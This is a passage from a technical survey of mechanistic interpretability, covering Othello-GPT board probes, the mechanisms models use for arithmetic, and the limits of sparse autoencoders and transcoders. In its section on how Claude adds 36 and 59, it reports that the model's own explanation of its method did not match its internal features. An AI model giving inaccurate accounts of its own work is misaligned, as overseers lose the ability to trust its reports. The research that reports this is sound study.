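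The patterns for legal moves meet this condition. Each one starts at a square, runs in one of the eight directions over one or more opposing discs, and ends on a disc of the player's own. This rule generates all 1,036 patterns that the researchers counted, 672 along rows and columns and 364 along diagonals, so someone who understands the rule doesn't need the list.

That sentence describes Othello, but the network's neurons might not work that way. If they did, the neurons for one square should look like shifted or rotated copies of those for another, and a researcher could describe one template instead of hundreds of neurons.

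There is some evidence of shared structure in how the network represents the board. The usual probes have 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, replaced them with a probe based on the tensor product. It learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each state, and converts the activation into a matrix B. Its score for a square s in state c is

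score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c

With 52 numbers per square and two per state, this probe was also 99% accurate, but it used 57.5% as many parameters as the separate probes. A standard compression method that ignores squares and states reached only 85% accuracy at the same size. The square vectors partly reproduced the layout of the board. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among the vectors were its neighbours on the board. The share was far lower when the researchers trained the same kind of probe on artificial random codes for the same positions. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network itself builds the board from separate vectors for squares and states.

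Other findings make a short description of Othello-GPT's rules less likely. The A4 rule is wrong whenever B4 or C4 holds a piece belonging to the player who moves next, whereas every check in the programmer's loop is exact. A description that generates the rules would also have to generate their mistakes and the later corrections, and account for the more than 1,000 neurons in layer 5 that the trees explain poorly.

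The analogy is limited because uniformity is a property of a family of circuits covering every input size, while Othello-GPT plays on a single board. For a single board, a program can always generate the list by printing it. The argument therefore needs a description that is much shorter than the list and still matches the network's weights. The tensor product probe shortens the description of the directions that represent the board by about 42%, but it doesn't shorten the list of rules that compute the board or find the legal moves.

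## Can a computation be nothing more than many simple detectors?

The work on Othello-GPT left open whether a short description could generate all of the network's local rules. Arithmetic is a useful comparison because it has several well-known short algorithms. Some reverse-engineered networks seem to do arithmetic with a compact algorithm, while others seem to use a large collection of rules.

### Adding up small pushes

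In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues argued that language models also do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", rules that each make certain answers slightly more likely. They studied four models, mainly Meta's Llama3-8B, on short problems such as "226 − 68 =". Llama3-8B treats each number up to 1,000 as one token, so it must produce the whole answer in one step. It solved 84% to 97% of the problems correctly, depending on the operation.

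To find the parts that matter, the researchers replaced the activation of one attention head or MLP block at a time with its activation from a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =". Only a few heads had a large effect, and six were enough for addition. These heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last token, where the MLP blocks in the second half of the network produce the answer. Linear probes could read the answer accurately only at that token, from layer 16 onwards.

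They then patched single neurons in these 16 later blocks and kept the 200 most influential in each, about 1.5% of the total. This gave 3,200 neurons for each operation. To label a neuron, they recorded its activity on all pairs of numbers and compared the result with a list of possible rules.

| Type of rule | Example of when the neuron is active |
|---|---|
| Range | The answer is between 150 and 180 |
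| Remainder | The first number leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 |
| Digit pattern | The answer has a 6 in the tens place |
| Identical numbers | The two numbers are equal |
| Several results (division only) | The answer is 4, 5 or 7 |

They found at least one rule for 91% of the neurons, but this figure doesn't measure accuracy. The match can also be loose, because they assigned a rule to a neuron if at least 60% of the problems it responded to most strongly fitted that rule.

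Nikankin and colleagues measured how much of the model's behaviour the circuit accounts for by fixing everything outside it at its average activity. With complete MLP blocks in the circuit, the correct answer's score, relative to the highest score, stayed at 96% of its normal level. Keeping only the 200 chosen neurons in each later block also preserved most of the score. They call this measure faithfulness, although it compares only outputs.

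Suppose that three neurons are active for 226 − 68, and each adds 1 to the score of every answer that fits its rule:

| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Between 130 and 160 | Ends in 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 157 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Only 158 fits all three rules, though each rule alone also fits other numbers. The neuron for answers between 150 and 180 is real, and the other two are made up for the example. Real neurons also differ in how strongly they affect the output.

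Ablation supports this account. When the researchers removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%. It usually fell less on other problems. They also tried removing neurons whose rules applied to each particular problem. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined. Removing randomly chosen important neurons reduced accuracy much less.

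Llama3-8B's mistakes also seem to result from small differences in the neurons' combined support for competing answers. Problems it got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than those it got right, but these neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support.

This evidence mainly concerns the last step. A neuron that detects an answer between 150 and 180 depends on both numbers, so the network has already done much of the subtraction before the neuron activates. Nikankin and colleagues found some of the earlier features this requires in the first MLP block, such as neurons that detect numbers near 170 or numbers ending in 8. This leaves open how later neurons turn facts about two separate numbers into a fact about their difference.

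### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced more of these steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They replaced its MLP neurons with 30 million learned features and mapped which features influenced which others on a single prompt. For "36+59=", they found two paths that run in parallel:

- **Rough size:** a feature for "add something near 57" leads to one for "something near 36 plus something near 60", and then to "the sum is near 92".
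- **Last digit:** features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to one for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", and then to "the sum ends in 5".

The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. The rough path doesn't need to be very accurate, because any estimate less than 5 away from the true sum gives the right answer.

The middle feature in the last-digit path works like an entry in an addition table. A network might need this step because a neuron can't detect "the sum ends in 5" from a weighted sum of separate signals for the two digits. The statement is true of 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 but not of 6 + 8 and 7 + 9, which is the XOR pattern again. An extra layer of detectors for particular pairs of digits solves this problem.

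The table entry for 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this entry with one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

They also asked Claude how it had got 95. It described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The features for this prompt were the same as before, so Claude's description of what it had done was inaccurate.

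Claude's method of addition shows that a set of detectors can also be an algorithm. Its two paths amount to a short recipe: estimate the sum, look up its last digit, and choose the nearest number with that digit. The method taught in school also relies on a memorised table for single digits.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues found a more compact algorithm in a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. The network adds numbers modulo 113, giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 30 = 130, so the answer is 17. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised these, and only much later began to answer nearly all the other pairs correctly.

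The network places each number on a circle, so that adding two numbers means adding their angles. With frequency k, the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The network stores the sine and cosine of this angle and combines them using two trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

One of the network's frequencies is k = 14, which turns the angle by about 44.6° for each step of 1. The number 100 then lies at about 140°, with cosine −0.77 and sine 0.64. The number 30 lies at about 258°, with cosine −0.21 and sine −0.98. The identities give

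cosine: (−0.77)(−0.21) − (0.64)(−0.98) = 0.16 + 0.63 = 0.79

sine: (0.64)(−0.21) + (−0.77)(−0.98) = −0.13 + 0.75 = 0.62

This is the point at about 38°, which is where 17 lies. To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

This step is a weighted sum, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each candidate. The score is 1 for c = 17 and lower for every other number. But 25 still scores 0.998, because it is eight steps from 17, and eight steps of 44.6° make almost a full turn. The network separates the two by adding the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). At frequency 35, for example, 25 scores −0.99. If all five count equally, the total is 5 for 17 and about 1.4 for 25.

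The weights fit this account closely. The vectors for the input numbers contain significant amounts of only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the rest of the network uses five of those six. The weights from the neurons to the output scores are almost entirely made up of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of these five frequencies. Along each direction, the matching sine or cosine of w(a + b) explains between 93% and 98% of the variation in the neurons' activity.

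Nanda and colleagues also tested the algorithm by ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores greatly increased the network's loss, a measure of its prediction error. Removing everything except the five frequencies reduced the loss by 70%. When they removed the ten directions from the neurons' activity, the network did worse than random guessing.

Most of the neurons fit as well. For 433 of the 512, a formula with sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85% of the neuron's activity. Replacing all 433 with their formulas did not change accuracy. A researcher who didn't know the algorithm could have described the 44 neurons for frequency 14 as 44 separate detectors, each active for certain combinations of a and b. One formula with different constants describes all 44 and explains why the network has them.

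Diffusion models, a type of network that generates images, can also learn this method. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same identities in a diffusion model trained to do modular addition with pictures of numbers.

### The clock and the pizza

Knowing that a network represents numbers as points on a circle does not show how it adds them. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar transformers to add modulo 59. One used ordinary attention, and the other always gave each input the same attention weight. Both learned to place the numbers on circles, but only the one with ordinary attention added their angles, a method the researchers call the Clock.

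The other network used a method called the Pizza, which finds the point halfway between the two numbers and uses its direction from the centre to determine the answer. On a clock face, with addition modulo 12, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2, as does the midpoint of 12 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4. The numbers 6 and 10 also add up to 4, but their midpoint lies towards 8, directly opposite 2. All pairs with the answer 4 therefore have their midpoints on one line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, and the areas around these lines look like slices of pizza.

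The Clock method multiplies information about the two numbers, which attention can do. The Pizza method needs only an average and absolute values. Neurons can easily compute absolute values, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

They also make different mistakes. On the clock face, 5 and 11 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. The same is true of 4 and 10, although 5 + 11 and 4 + 10 have different answers. The formulas for the scores show this weakness:

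Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is zero when a and b are exactly opposite, so every candidate gets the same score. A network can work around this by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

Zhong and colleagues tested the constant-attention network by keeping only one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. With one circle, the network got 32.8% of the sums right, and the errors depended on the difference between a and b, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, while the network with ordinary attention got every sum right.

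Another test measured how a score responds to small changes in the vectors for a and b. In a Pizza network, only the average of the two vectors matters, so the same change to either one should have the same effect. The similarity of the effects, where 100% means they are identical in direction, was 99.4% for the network with constant attention and 33.4% for the one with ordinary attention.

A probe for position on the circle would work on the number vectors of both networks, so it couldn't distinguish their methods, which differ in what the network does with the vectors afterwards. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza method in parallel, and others whose number vectors did not lie on circles.

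Large models can also differ despite having similar representations. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found periodic patterns in the way many language models represent numbers. But a model's training data, architecture, tokenizer and optimiser affect whether a linear classifier can use these patterns to separate numbers.

### Trigonometry in language models

Language models may also use circles for ordinary addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They found that the models represent each number as a point on a kind of helix, described by nine values. One value increases steadily with the number, and the other eight give its position on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps.

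To test this in GPT-J, they replaced the activation for the first number with the activation for a different number and measured how much this raised the score of the new correct answer. The real activation raised it by 8.34 at the most effective layer, a reconstruction from the nine helix values by 7.21, nine values from a standard compression method by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms by 3.09.

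They propose that GPT-J adds as follows:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token.
2. MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b.
3. MLP blocks in layers 19 to 27 use this helix to raise the score of the answer.

GPT-J could still solve 80% of the problems when all but about 1% of its neurons were fixed at their averages. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to the remaining neurons with fitted sums of waves, the model kept about 75% of the performance. They did not find out how the MLP blocks in step 2 combine the two helices. They suspect the blocks use trigonometric identities, but a different procedure could produce the same waves, as happens in the Pizza networks.

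The heuristics and the helix may partly describe the same neurons. If a neuron's activity follows a wave that repeats every 10 steps, it is most active for sums with a particular last digit, so a researcher could label it "the answer ends in 5". A neuron with a period of 100 is active over a wide range of answers and could look like a range detector. But Nikankin and colleagues also found a neuron in Llama3-8B that responds to answers divisible by 8, which doesn't match any of the four periods. They think waves are only one part of a more varied mechanism.

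The studies also tested the models in different conditions. Kantamneni and Tegmark added instructions to the prompt and used numbers below 100, and GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right. Nikankin and colleagues used bare problems with numbers up to 300, and GPT-J got only 23% of the sums right.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) connect the two accounts more directly in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 to 8, August's number, to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. It doesn't move six steps around a circle of months, even though it represents months in a circle.

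Most of the evidence comes from swapping activations between different kinds of problem. Copying the result of "6+8=" into a question about months usually made the model answer "February". Copying from a question about months into an addition problem made the model output the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. Even when the model had got the month wrong, it had computed the right sum in 63% of the swaps but failed to convert it into the right month.

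Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer. The model uses the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. The neurons form separate groups, each of which computes the sum for one period, such as 2, 5 or 10. A single neuron looks like a simple detector, but its group produces one of the waves that represent the sum.

The waves are probably not the whole mechanism. Feucht and colleagues changed the model's answers by editing the waves, but they had to make them ten times stronger than normal. They take this as a sign that the waves alone may not fully override the model's later computation.

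### When a list of detectors is enough

A list of detectors can fully explain how a network performs a task if the detectors contribute to the answer nearly independently and we know how the network computes each one.

A researcher can test whether detectors are independent by comparing how much the answer's score falls when they are removed separately and together, as in the earlier example of two features that feed one neuron. Accuracy is less useful because it depends only on which answer has the highest score. In the example of 226 − 68, the three neurons' pushes are completely independent, but removing any one neuron leaves 158 tied with another number. The ablations by Nikankin and colleagues mostly measure accuracy, so they show that the detectors matter but not that they are independent. Some probably aren't, since neurons that respond to just one of the numbers in a problem seem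 to supply information to later neurons.

The more of the task a detector's label covers, the more important it is to explain how the network computes that detector. A detector for "the first number ends in 6" needs little further explanation, because the network can get this from a single token. A detector for "the answer is 158" would leave nearly all of the subtraction unexplained, just as the single feature for parity did.

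By these standards, the explanation of the network that adds modulo 113 is close to complete. The network's five frequencies contribute to the scores by addition, and the trigonometric identities show where each contribution comes from. The main gap is how the attention block and the neurons carry out the multiplication. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that neither they nor Nanda and colleagues could isolate this step.

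Knowing where a detector comes from also helps to predict a network's mistakes. A researcher who knows only that a network represents a + b on a circle would have no reason to expect more errors for some pairs of numbers than for others. If they also know that the network computes this representation by averaging the two inputs, they can predict that it will have trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle.

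## How much of a language model do lists of learned features reproduce?

The network that adds modulo 113 has so few possible inputs that researchers could check their account of it on all of them. A language model has too many possible inputs for this, so researchers train dictionaries of thousands or millions of features, replace part of the model with them, and measure how much its predictions change.

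The results depend heavily on the test. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a replacement for a small language model that matched the original's most likely next token 98.7% of the time on a small set of prompts for studying the memory of AI agents. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all of a model's MLP blocks at once and, on varied text, got the same token as the original for about half of their prompts. A November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues still gave a figure of about 50%.

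### The sparse autoencoder and the substitution test

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard sparse autoencoder as

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The first line is the encoder, which turns an activation x into a list z with one number for each dictionary entry. Each entry works much like a linear probe for a property that nobody chose beforehand. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each entry's direction by its number and adds the results to get the reconstruction, x̂.

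Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second term adds up the absolute values of the numbers in z, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets its weight relative to the first.

A small example shows why the reconstruction is usually imperfect. Suppose an activation is (1.3, 1.6), λ is 0.2, and the dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions, with strengths 1.3 and 1.6, reproduce the activation exactly, but the penalty is 0.2 × 2.9 = 0.58. The third direction alone, with a strength of 2, gives (1.2, 1.6). Its squared error is 0.01 and its penalty is 0.4, for a total of 0.41. Training therefore favours the third direction alone, even though it leaves an error. Gao and colleagues preferred a variant called TopK, which has no penalty and keeps only the k largest entries.

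To find out whether the errors matter, researchers feed x̂ back into the model in place of x, let the remaining layers run as usual, and measure the rise in loss. The loss L is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual score:

share of loss recovered = (L_zero − L_reconstruction) / (L_zero − L_original)

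L_zero is the loss when every number in the activation is set to zero. A score of 1 means that the reconstruction does not increase the loss, and 0 means that it is no better than setting the activation to zero.

In 2024 Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on one layer of GPT-4. It recovered 98.2% of the loss. Yet when the dictionary's reconstruction replaced the layer's original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

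The two figures differ so much because deleting a whole layer's activations ruins a model. Suppose the original loss is 2 and the loss after deletion is 12. A score of 98.2% then corresponds to a loss of 2.18. Late in training, a model needs a great deal of computing to reduce its loss by that extra 0.18. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small language model reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, 2.84 after about 27%, and 2.71 at the end. The comparison with training compute is therefore more informative than the percentage score, although few researchers report it.

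A score for one layer may not apply to the next. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that dictionaries recovered most of a model's performance in its first two layers, much less in the next three, and gradually more in the layers after that.

### Patterns in the error

A sparse autoencoder's error is the part of the original activation it fails to reconstruct, x − x̂. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) asked whether this error is just noise. Using activations from Gemma and Llama models, they fitted weighted sums that predict the error from the original activation, then tested them on 97,000 activations they had not used for fitting.

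The weighted sums explained 15% to 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the dictionary, and 70% to 95% of the variation in its size. Noise unrelated to the activation would be impossible to predict, so the dictionaries were apparently missing whole groups of directions. Larger dictionaries also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

Engels and colleagues then separated the part of the error that a weighted sum can predict from the part that it can't. In the middle layers they studied most closely, larger dictionaries with the same number of active features reduced the predictable part, but the rest stayed roughly constant. If this trend continues, no dictionary of this kind will remove the rest, however large. Similarly, Gao and colleagues had found that their error curves were fitted better by including a constant that didn't shrink as the dictionary grew.

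When Engels and colleagues trained new sparse autoencoders on the unpredictable part, the reconstructions were worse and the features harder to interpret than for the predictable part. This suggests that the unpredictable part contains fewer ordinary features that a larger dictionary would find, and perhaps some structure that isn't a sum of separate directions. It still accounted for a share of the damage to the model's predictions in proportion to its size.

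### Replacing every MLP block

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network but not how the network computes the next ones. A transcoder is built like a sparse autoencoder but is meant to describe that step, by predicting an MLP block's output from the block's input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) tested transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders.

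Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer's MLP block and all later ones. The predicted output of block ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = W₁→ℓ a₁ + W₂→ℓ a₂ + … + W_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

where a₁ contains the activities of the features in layer 1, and W₁→ℓ contains the directions that those features add to block ℓ. A feature that would otherwise need a copy in each of several layers can then appear just once.

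They built a replacement model by putting these predictions in place of all the MLP blocks and leaving the attention blocks unchanged. Their largest version for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active for each token, and an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%. This version chose the same next token as the original model half of the time.

To exclude easy tokens, Ameisen and colleagues tested only those that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Agreement across all tokens would probably be higher.

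Errors also build up from layer to layer. As a rough illustration, suppose that each of 17 replaced blocks has an independent 96% chance of leaving the top prediction unchanged. The chance that all 17 do so is 0.96¹⁷, or about 50%. In practice the errors are not independent, because earlier errors change the residual stream that later blocks receive. The researchers had trained the transcoder only on activations from the original model, which did not contain these errors.

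### Attribution graphs

Since the replacement model is often wrong, Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for every prompt they study:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record where each attention head attends and how the model normalises the residual stream.
2. They run the replacement model with these recorded values fixed.
3. At every layer and token, they add whatever the features failed to reconstruct. These additions are called error nodes.
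4. They calculate how much each active feature, token and error node contributes to each later feature and to the output.
5. They prune the result, keeping only the parts that most influence the output.

The corrected model matches the original exactly only because of the third step, so the match is not evidence that the features are right. Fixing attention and normalisation makes the input to each feature a simple sum. If an earlier feature has an activity of 2 and a connection of weight 0.5 to a later one, it adds 1 to the later feature's input. The diagram of these contributions is called an attribution graph.

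Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", which combine with features for "say a capital" to produce "Austin". The "Dallas" features also contribute directly to "Austin". To test the path through "Texas", the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features in the original model and switched on "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then output "Sacramento".

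Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than errors. The completeness score is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that comes from features or tokens. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that researchers can trace back to the prompt. If error nodes supply 20% of the input at every step, completeness is 0.8, but after three steps the replacement score is 0.8³, or about 0.5. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes software for training cross-layer transcoders, reports scores of about 0.95 and 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, which are much smaller models than Claude. Neither score covers how attention selects tokens.

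Pruning makes the graphs readable but less complete. For one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, and a version pruned to 55 nodes scored 0.70.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own judgement, and they add that even the successful cases show only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues describe several kinds of failure:

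- **Attention:** Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows only that "Sally" came earlier in the text. The interesting step is that attention looks for the word that followed "Aunt" last time, and the method takes attention as given.
- **Errors:** When a request for malware had scrambled spelling and capital letters, nearly all the nodes on those tokens were error nodes. Nobody could trace why the model refused.
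- **Inactive features:** The model has "can't answer" features that familiar names switch off. A graph contains only active features, so it leaves out those that the model has suppressed.

### Right outputs from the wrong mechanism

Even a replacement with no error might work differently from the original. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a simple case. The original network computes the absolute value of each of its inputs separately, using two neurons per input. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned exactly these neurons. Olah then made one particular input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear in about 5% of the training data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that recognises p and produces the whole answer:

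p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

The ordinary features for the first three inputs also changed so that they stayed off for p. This solution is sparser because one active feature replaces three. But the original network doesn't treat p differently from any other input.

The original network and the transcoder respond differently when the input changes slightly. With λ = 0.5 and b = 0.5, for example, the extra feature has an activity of 1 for p, which gives the correct output. If the first input falls from 1 to 0.8, the original network lowers only its first output, to 0.8. The feature's activity falls to 0.9, so the transcoder lowers all three outputs to 0.9, provided its other features stay off.

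Olah added a training penalty for any difference in how the transcoder and the original network respond to small changes in the input. In this example, the memorising feature disappeared. Olah calls the work very preliminary and notes that a perfect match may not be desirable if the original network uses superposition.

Another weakness of cross-layer transcoders is that their features can skip steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a small network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) in two steps, first the XORs and then the AND. The transcoder reproduced every output but computed the final answer directly from the four inputs. A researcher who trusted it would conclude that the answer doesn't depend on the two XORs. The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts because a feature that is already active can contribute to later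 layers while adding little to the penalty.

For real models, researchers check the graphs against interventions. Ameisen and colleagues ablated features in the original model, and the effects on other features correlated at 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted. They also made the same changes in the original model and in the corrected replacement model. One layer later the effects were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. Over more layers the effects became less similar, especially in size, so the graphs are more reliable for a single step than for a long chain of steps.

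### Different dictionaries from the same model

If a dictionary lists the features that a model uses, training the dictionary again should give the same list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the entries of the two dictionaries as closely as possible and counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match.

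Two dictionaries of 131,000 entries trained on the same MLP block of Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their entries. Two dictionaries of about 33,000 entries for the much smaller Pythia-160M shared 42%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the entries in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of these unshared entries had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and the closest entry in the other dictionary was unrelated. So any single dictionary is likely to miss features that a researcher would find interesting. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but not a complete list of the model's own features.

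The overlap depends on the method. Older sparse autoencoders, which use ReLU and a sparsity penalty, were more consistent than TopK ones. Earlier work on GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries, had found an overlap of more than 90%. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial defence of lists of learned features. In their experiments, the features that reappeared across training runs carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others had little effect individually, and many responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. Even the features that did not reappear were not arbitrary, because different runs often found the same small subspace but divided it into different directions. Similarly, north and east describe the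 same plane on a map as northeast and northwest, although the two pairs have no direction in common.

Features don't necessarily become more stable as their number grows. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) trained transcoders of different sizes on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. About 9,800 of 32,000 features reappeared in a second run, compared with about 22,000 of a million, or roughly 2%. At most sizes, more than half of the recurring features closely matched single neurons.

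*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that feature dictionaries for Pythia-160M recovered about 97% of the loss, and that ten times as much training data raised this score by only half a point. The study concludes that such scores don't guarantee reproducible features.

### Tests with known features and random directions

With artificial data, researchers know the true features and can check directly whether a dictionary finds them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made each artificial activation by adding up about 20 directions from a set of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They gave each sparse autoencoder the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active features.

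When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of sparse autoencoder tested explained about 71% of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, but BatchTopK recovered only three of the 3,200 while still explaining about two thirds of the variation. A sparse autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well while recovering almost none of the true features, although this is not inevitable.

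Korznikov and colleagues then used real language models to compare ordinary sparse autoencoders with restricted ones, in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. The table gives the main scores, where higher is better.

| Test | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (share of variation explained) | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
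| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

This resembles the dead salmon problem. If a test gives nearly the same score with and without learned directions, a high score doesn't show that the directions are the model's own.

One of the restricted versions kept each direction's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher, which still allows a rotation of up to 37 degrees. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular feature, so a turn of that size can add a substantial component along the feature. This version could therefore have learned a fair amount, and the versions that completely fixed the encoder or the decoder are a stricter comparison.

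### Features that split

A feature in a small dictionary often turns into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, which researchers call feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each "say 'during'" feature covered only some of the prompts, and the features became more specific as the dictionary grew. The researchers had to group such features by hand to draw a readable graph.

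Splitting can also leave gaps. Paulo and Belrose describe a case from earlier work in which a general feature for words starting with "L" may stay off for "lion", because the dictionary has a separate feature for that word. The label "starts with L" is then wrong, and the error is hard to notice. They also cite evidence that a second sparse autoencoder, trained on the directions of the first, can break the first one's features into more specific ones, which would mean that a dictionary's entries are not basic units.

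Bushnaq and colleagues measured how much features split by training transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 features on the same small language model. The number of features in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size, and a geometric check indicated that the larger dictionaries mostly split old features instead of adding new ones.

A dictionary with a separate entry for every activation in the data would pass the substitution test without any loss, but it would be a lookup table. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active entry at a time and have no useful structure. A high share of reproduced behaviour is therefore evidence of understanding only if the list is also much simpler than the behaviour it reproduces.

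### Comparisons with ordinary probes

In a 2025 test by Kantamneni and colleagues, described by Shabalin and Piotrowski, probes built on sparse autoencoder features did no better than standard linear probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks. Sparse autoencoders would be useful despite the faults described above if they detected concepts better than simpler methods. Korznikov and colleagues cite other studies from 2025 in which sparse autoencoders did worse than expected in practical applications.

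One reply is that such comparisons measure the wrong thing. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how well single features and single neurons could detect 1,500 common two-word phrases. The neurons scored 0.988 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the text that activated each chosen neuron most strongly almost never contained the right phrase, whereas for the transcoder features it did in 75.6% of cases. A neuron can separate the examples in a test even if other text activates it more strongly than the phrase does, so an accuracy score can hide a real advantage of learned features.

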